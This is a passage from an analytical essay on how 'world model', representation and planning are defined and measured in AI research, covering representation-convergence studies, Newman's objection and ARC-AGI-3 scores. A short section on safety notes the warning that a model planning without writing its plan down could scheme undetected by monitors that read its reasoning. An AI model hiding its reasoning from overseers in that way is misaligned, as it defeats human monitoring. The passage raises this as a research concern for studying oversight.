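Counting the model's three most probable answers raised the compass score to 60%. The smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions. GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the original, so it wasn't just recalling familiar pairs of codes and names.

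The colour scores are somewhat generous because "red" counted as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". The grids and codes are also text, so the experiment links words to other symbols that represent the world.

### Whether vision and language networks converge

A bolder claim is that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared representation of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

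score = average of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

N_image(i) and N_text(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the image and text networks, where k is ten. Better language models scored higher, up to 0.16. The *chance baseline*, the score expected from two networks with unrelated representations, is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The match is therefore real, but the networks share fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong match.

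They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of two observations equal, apart from a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and each of these belongs to only one event. Then pictures and captions occur together in the same patterns, and both networks learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues conclude that a language model could achieve some grounding in the visual domain without any paired images. They also accept that real pictures and captions carry different information. A caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech".

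#### What survives a better baseline

Other measures compare all the similarities at once. Their chance baseline can be well above zero, and it rises with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole calculation many times. They counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

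The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common overall measure but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

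Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a larger collection, the vision network may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the vision-language score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 after the same kind of enlargement, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

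The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection that size. Agreement also held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. So vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words. Newer language models also showed less alignment than the 2024 trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests.

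Shuffling can't detect similarity that comes from a shared design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models, but probably a smaller one for comparisons of language models with vision networks, which start from different inputs.

### Newman's objection and the colour wheel

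Even a perfect match might not be enough. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know little about the physical world except its structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any sufficiently large set of things can be given any structure. Suppose a relation R holds among some items. Pair each item a with a different thing g(a), then define a new relation R′ by the rule

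R′(g(a), g(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

For example, we can label six cups A to F and call two cups "adjacent" when a street joins the junctions with the same letters. The pattern of streets then fits the cups as well as it fits the town. Saying that some relation among the cups has this structure therefore adds little to saying that there are six cups.

Allowing only ordinary relations, such as similarity of hue, still leaves a difficulty. Put six hues at equal distances around a wheel, and suppose a network has six states whose similarities match the distances perfectly. Here are two ways to pair them, the second obtained by turning the wheel two places:

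| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairing | red | yellow | green | cyan | blue | magenta |
| Turned two places | green | cyan | blue | magenta | red | yellow |

In both rows, states 1 and 2 stand for neighbouring hues, and states 1 and 4 for opposite ones. Every other pair of states also has the same relation in both rows, so the relations don't determine whether state 1 is about red or green. Of the 720 ways to pair six states with six hues, 12 preserve every distance. Six of these are rotations, and the other six reverse the order.

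*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related worry that, in the convergence experiments, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation if they lack a criterion that determines what a state is about.

#### Colours are not symmetrical

The wheel of colours people see isn't symmetrical. Vivid yellow is lighter than the other vivid hues, so turning the wheel would put a darker hue in yellow's place. Reversing the wheel around yellow would swap red with green, but vivid green is lighter than vivid red. With enough irregularities like these, only one way of matching up the colours preserves the structure.

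A whole vocabulary is far more irregular than six hues. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that matched word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without prior information about which words correspond. But Koepke and colleagues report that matching words to pictures without paired examples has worked only in restricted settings, such as a set of 100 image categories. This reply depends on a close match, and a τ of 0.24 is probably too loose to reveal small differences between orientations.

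#### A few fixed points

If something outside the structure links state 1 to red, only two of the 12 pairings remain. Also linking state 2 to yellow leaves one, but linking state 4 to cyan instead would still leave two, because reversing the wheel keeps red and its opposite, cyan, in place.

The rotated worlds come close to testing this. GPT-3 followed whichever orientation the examples gave it, so what it had learned from text did not settle the orientation by itself. This supports the weaker view that structure reduces how much contact with the world a system needs. That view is more plausible than the claim that structure is enough, and Harnad could largely accept it, since his "zebra" example also relies on a few words learned through the senses. Captions, cameras or a word's history among its speakers might supply the fixed points.

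#### Natural relations only

A defender of structure can also reject "adjacent" as a relation among the cups, because someone invented it to produce the match. Similarity of colour is a natural relation, which exists whether or not anyone compares it with a network. This reply deals with the cups but not with the wheel, because turning the wheel preserves a natural relation.

The restriction also has to apply inside the network. Researchers choose how to measure similarity there, and Gröger and colleagues got different results with different measures. Counting only the relations that the network itself uses would be less arbitrary.

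### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) lists use as one of three criteria for representation, all drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

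Harding imagines a network that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if the network has a state that represents parts of speech and is wrong in this case. Researchers can use probes to test whether activations carry information about parts of speech, and delete that information to test whether the network uses it. To test for error, they can alter or correct what the activations encode and check whether the network's treatment of the input changes to match.

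| Experiment | Information | Use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Yes, about colour | Not tested | Not tested |
| Patel and Pavlick | Suggested by the answers | Suggested by the answers | Only for answers, not internal states |
| Huh and colleagues | Yes, about broad categories | Not tested | Not tested |
| Edits to OthelloGPT's board | Yes | Yes | Yes, for edited boards |

The Othello edits come closest to meeting all three criteria. An edited board misrepresents the game that was played, and the network's next moves fit the edited board. Nobody ran a similar test on BERT by changing the position of "red" in its activations to see whether the model would then treat tomatoes as a different colour.

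Philosophers disagree about how much to require for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if carrying information were enough, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world. By that standard, the colour study would already show that they represent colour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the error criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the criterion redundant but adds other requirements, including coherence.

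A state can be wrong only if something determines what it is about, so dropping the error criterion makes Newman's objection harder to answer. Harding ties each representation to a task with a measure of better and worse outputs, and that measure can come from outside the network. In the rotated grids, "north" could be the right label for a 1 on the east side, but only because of the examples in the prompt.

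## How the lack of shared definitions affects assessment

Most people encounter these disputes through a score in a table or a claim in an announcement. Even an accurate score can support different conclusions, depending on what the testers meant by "world model" or "planning".

### Scores with no common scale

In their survey, Zidan and colleagues point out that people may call a video generator a world model because its clips score well for realism, even if it can't predict the results of actions. The same people may dismiss a small predictor that supports good planning as too limited.

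The usual score for video is the Fréchet Video Distance. A network trained to classify real footage turns each clip into a list of features, and the score measures how far the features of generated clips differ, overall, from those of real ones. Lower is better, but Zidan and colleagues cite a finding that anyone can halve the distance by selecting clips in which nothing moves. For Atari games, researchers use a human-normalised score instead:

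(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

If a random player gets 200 points, a person 1,000 and the agent 600, the agent's human-normalized score is 0.5. No calculation converts this score into a distance between generated and real videos or a robot arm's success rate, so we can't use such figures to tell which system has the better world model.

Two tests in the same field can also give conflicting results. In an *open-loop* driving test, a program predicts the path of a car in recorded traffic, and the score is the average distance between predicted and actual positions. In a *closed-loop* test, the program drives in a simulator, so its moves affect the input it gets next. Zidan and colleagues describe models that did well in open-loop tests mainly by using the car's current speed and heading. In the six-junction town, a program that always predicts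 "straight on" would be right from A through B to C and wrong only at the turn south to F. Its average error in an open-loop test might be small, but in a closed-loop test it would leave the road at C.

### What a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games that test how well people and AI agents cope with something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels of a game combine what the player could learn in earlier ones.

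The score for a completed level is

(moves in the human baseline / moves the agent made)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning and tool use don't count as moves. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the Foundation's statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person can.

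In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

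OpenAI had already complained about the effect of the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Yet the results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without naming the harness, so a reader could easily credit the newer model with the whole difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit, because GPT-6's 62.7% with the standard harness was also a very large improvement.

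ARC Prize describes "modeling" as turning observations into a general model that predicts future states, and planning as finding a path of actions to the goal and correcting it when necessary. The score measures neither separately. Here is what Astra's results show under the definitions in use elsewhere:

| Definition | What the results show | What else it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Astra wasted few moves, so it probably anticipated what most of them would do | Correct predictions for moves it hasn't tried, including bad ones |
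| Scene generator | Nothing, since Astra outputs moves | Generated frames |
| Internal state model | Nothing directly | Probes and interventions on its activations |
| Recovered structure | It coped with the states it reached | Matching predictions after different routes to one state, and different ones where the states differ |
| Valid plans | Its moves reached the goal | A complete plan, submitted before the first move |
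| Forward and backward planning | Its notes sometimes list later moves | Evidence that changing an encoded later move changes the earlier ones |
| Search | It may have compared alternatives | A new first move when someone blocks the chosen route |

The evidence that Astra has a predictive model is fairly strong. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error. Its notes also record the state, such as the player's coordinates, the direction the player faces and whether the player is carrying anything.

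Success on a single level is much weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves with a false theory of what clicking did. That level could be finished despite the error, but the second required the real rule, and the model never recovered.

*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) uses a more direct test, running an agent's model and the real game from the same point with the same actions, including actions the agent didn't take. The Foundation could also test for recovered structure with its existing software, which checks its games by building a graph of their states and merging different sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The compression test needs those sequences.

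#### Success without a required simulator

Someone might define a world model more narrowly, as a program that simulates the game. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested whether agents benefit from being required to keep such a program. Some versions of the agent had to write and maintain a simulator, while another only had to keep a description in words. With GPT-5.5, requiring the simulator lowered the average score from 59 to 51 at one reasoning setting and from 73 to 70 at a higher one. The version that also had to simplify its simulator and check it against every recorded move did best throughout, but used far more computation.

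GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, then completed all 183 public levels with only the description in words, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The games were public before the model's release, so they may have been in its training data. The agent could also still write short programs. The result is therefore evidence against the need for a permanent simulator, but it doesn't show that the model succeeded without predicting anything.

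An agent can also have a simulator and fail to benefit from it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could use one before acting but rarely did, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with access to it than without.

#### What the low scores showed

The scores near zero in March were just as ambiguous. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that models failed because they misread the grid, not because they couldn't plan. On the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 200 to 300 moves without finishing when it received the grid as numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 moves when it received a picture, and in six when it also had a description of the scene and could run code. On a harder level, it failed with pictures alone but finished in six moves after it was told what each object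 did.

The first comparison rests on a single trial. Because the briefing also included the rules, the result shows that the model could plan when given much of the transition function, but not that perception had been the only obstacle. The Foundation had concluded that perception wasn't the limiting factor, because a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a version of one game. Whether or not perception was the limiting factor, the low scores were poor evidence that the models couldn't plan.

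### What outsiders can test

ARC Prize sees a model's moves and notes, but the Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning for Astra in a form that ARC Prize can't read. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard tests, so to analyse it, ARC Prize had to run it again in a different mode from the one that produced the official score.

Outsiders can still check a model's plans, ask it for predictions and compare its answers after different routes to the same state. The inductive bias probe requires fine-tuning, so they can use it only if the developer allows that. Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, so only the developer of a closed model, and anyone it gives access to, can apply definitions that depend on these methods. Public claims about leading models will therefore tend to rest on behavioural definitions, whether or not those are the best ones.

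Research on open models fills only part of the gap. Planning increased with size in the models that Hanna and Ameisen examined, so not finding a kind of planning in those models is weak evidence that a much larger model lacks it.

Outsiders can intervene on a model by editing its notes. Suppose a switch on an earlier level opened a door, and the model recorded this. A tester could change the note to say that the switch closes doors, then see whether the model avoids the next switch. The changed fact should no longer be visible on screen, or the model could correct the note by looking. If the model avoided the switch, this would show that the notes guide its moves, but not how its activations represent the game.

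Full access to the activations wouldn't always be enough to assess an agent's world model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that in current agents, the parts of a world model are usually spread across prompts, network weights, stored data, tools and control code.

### Safety claims that depend on the definition

People can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing anything down could scheme, or secretly pursue aims its developers would reject, without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

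Whether models can plan without writing the plan down depends heavily on what counts as planning. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model does this when it chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming. That is not alarming by itself. The finding of little backward planning in a model's couplets is not reassuring either, because researchers disagree about the couplets and planning a rhyme is weak evidence of how a model would plan a long series of actions. The ability that matters most for monitoring is closer to search, in which a model chooses a course of several actions by comparing their consequences and leaves no trace of this in the text.

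Astra's scores give only a hint about this. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 98.6% at the maximum. It evidently needed little private reasoning to play well, but it could still have worked out its moves in its visible replies. A better test would let it output only the next move and keep no notes, on levels where the right first move depends on what happens ten moves later.

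The other safety question is whether a world model could support guarantees about what a system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system will have only those effects.

For the driving program, the model could be the table of junctions, and the requirement could be that no car enters the closed street between C and F. A verifier would go through every junction the car can reach and check that the program never sends it into that street. The proof would cover only the movements listed in the table. If drivers at C who are told to go west sometimes turn south by mistake, and the table leaves this out, a car can reach the barrier even though the proof is valid.

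A guarantee of this kind needs an explicit transition function that people can inspect. Neither finding the car's position with a probe nor scoring high on a game provides one. Rodionov's agents came closer because they wrote their simulators as programs and checked them against recorded play. But he points out that a simulator can match past moves perfectly and still be wrong about moves nobody has made, and a safety guarantee may well depend on those.

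### The case against a single definition

Solving these problems may not require one official definition, since other sciences manage without one for some of their central terms. Biologists, for example, use several definitions of "species". One groups organisms that can interbreed, which works for most mammals but not for bacteria, because they reproduce by dividing. Another groups organisms by ancestry and covers both. Biologists choose the definition that suits the question, and they have made progress without settling on one.

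An early definition could also exclude the right idea. In 1970 the designers of STRIPS used "world model" for a description of a single state. If the field had made that definition official, researchers would have needed another name for the predictors they later built, which would have been a minor nuisance. But a definition also used to decide which work gets funded or published could do real harm. A definition tied to a test can also become outdated. ARC Prize had expected efficient use of moves to remain a dividing line between people and AI, but Astra crossed it within about six months of the first published scores.

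Chu and colleagues complain that papers can report strong progress under one meaning of "world model" but not be comparable under another. They want a common language, but one that keeps the differences between fields. Zidan and colleagues would settle for separate names, one for models that predict the results of actions and one for systems that generate realistic scenes.

The example of species supports having several definitions, but only if people say which one they are using. When a biologist reports a new species of bacterium, readers know whether the claim is about interbreeding. Announcements about AI often leave the definition unclear, which matters more when a company or regulator relies on the claim than when two researchers are arguing about theory.

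### An example of an assessable claim

Suppose someone claims that GPT-6.2 Astra builds a world model of games it has never seen. The following version could turn out to be false:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, at its highest reasoning setting, without code tools |
| Domain | The 55 ARC-AGI-3 games reserved for testing models through an external connection, after three completed levels of each |
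| Target state | The colour of every cell after five specified moves |
| Type of evidence | Written predictions for 20 sequences per game that the model hasn't tried |
| Baseline | The better of two simple predictors: one copies the current frame, and the other repeats the last recorded effect of each move |
| Threshold | The whole frame is right in at least 80% of the 1,100 cases, and at least 30 percentage points more often than with the baseline |

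The Foundation could find the right answers by replaying the model's game up to that point and then making the five moves.

Predictions should be scored by whole frames because most of the grid usually stays the same. If five moves change 40 of the 4,096 cells, a predictor that copies the old frame gets 99% of the cells right. For the same reason, the testers should use only sequences that change something. They should also report results for each game, since a model that misunderstands one rule of a game may fail most of that game's sequences and few in other games.

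The claim has to include the domain because accuracy in one setting may not carry over to others. *From Word to World* found that the reliability of language models as simulators depended on how complex the environment was and how well their training covered the behaviour in question. Accuracy thresholds are a matter of judgement. Eighty per cent might be enough for a game-playing agent but far too low for a safety guarantee.

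Someone who reserves "world model" for a readable internal state could accept a positive result and still reject the term. To test a claim about planning, testers could keep the same system and domain but require the model to submit all its moves for the next level before making the first. They would then block one of those moves, ask for a new plan, and compare the model's success rate with that of a program that keeps the old plan and skips the blocked move.
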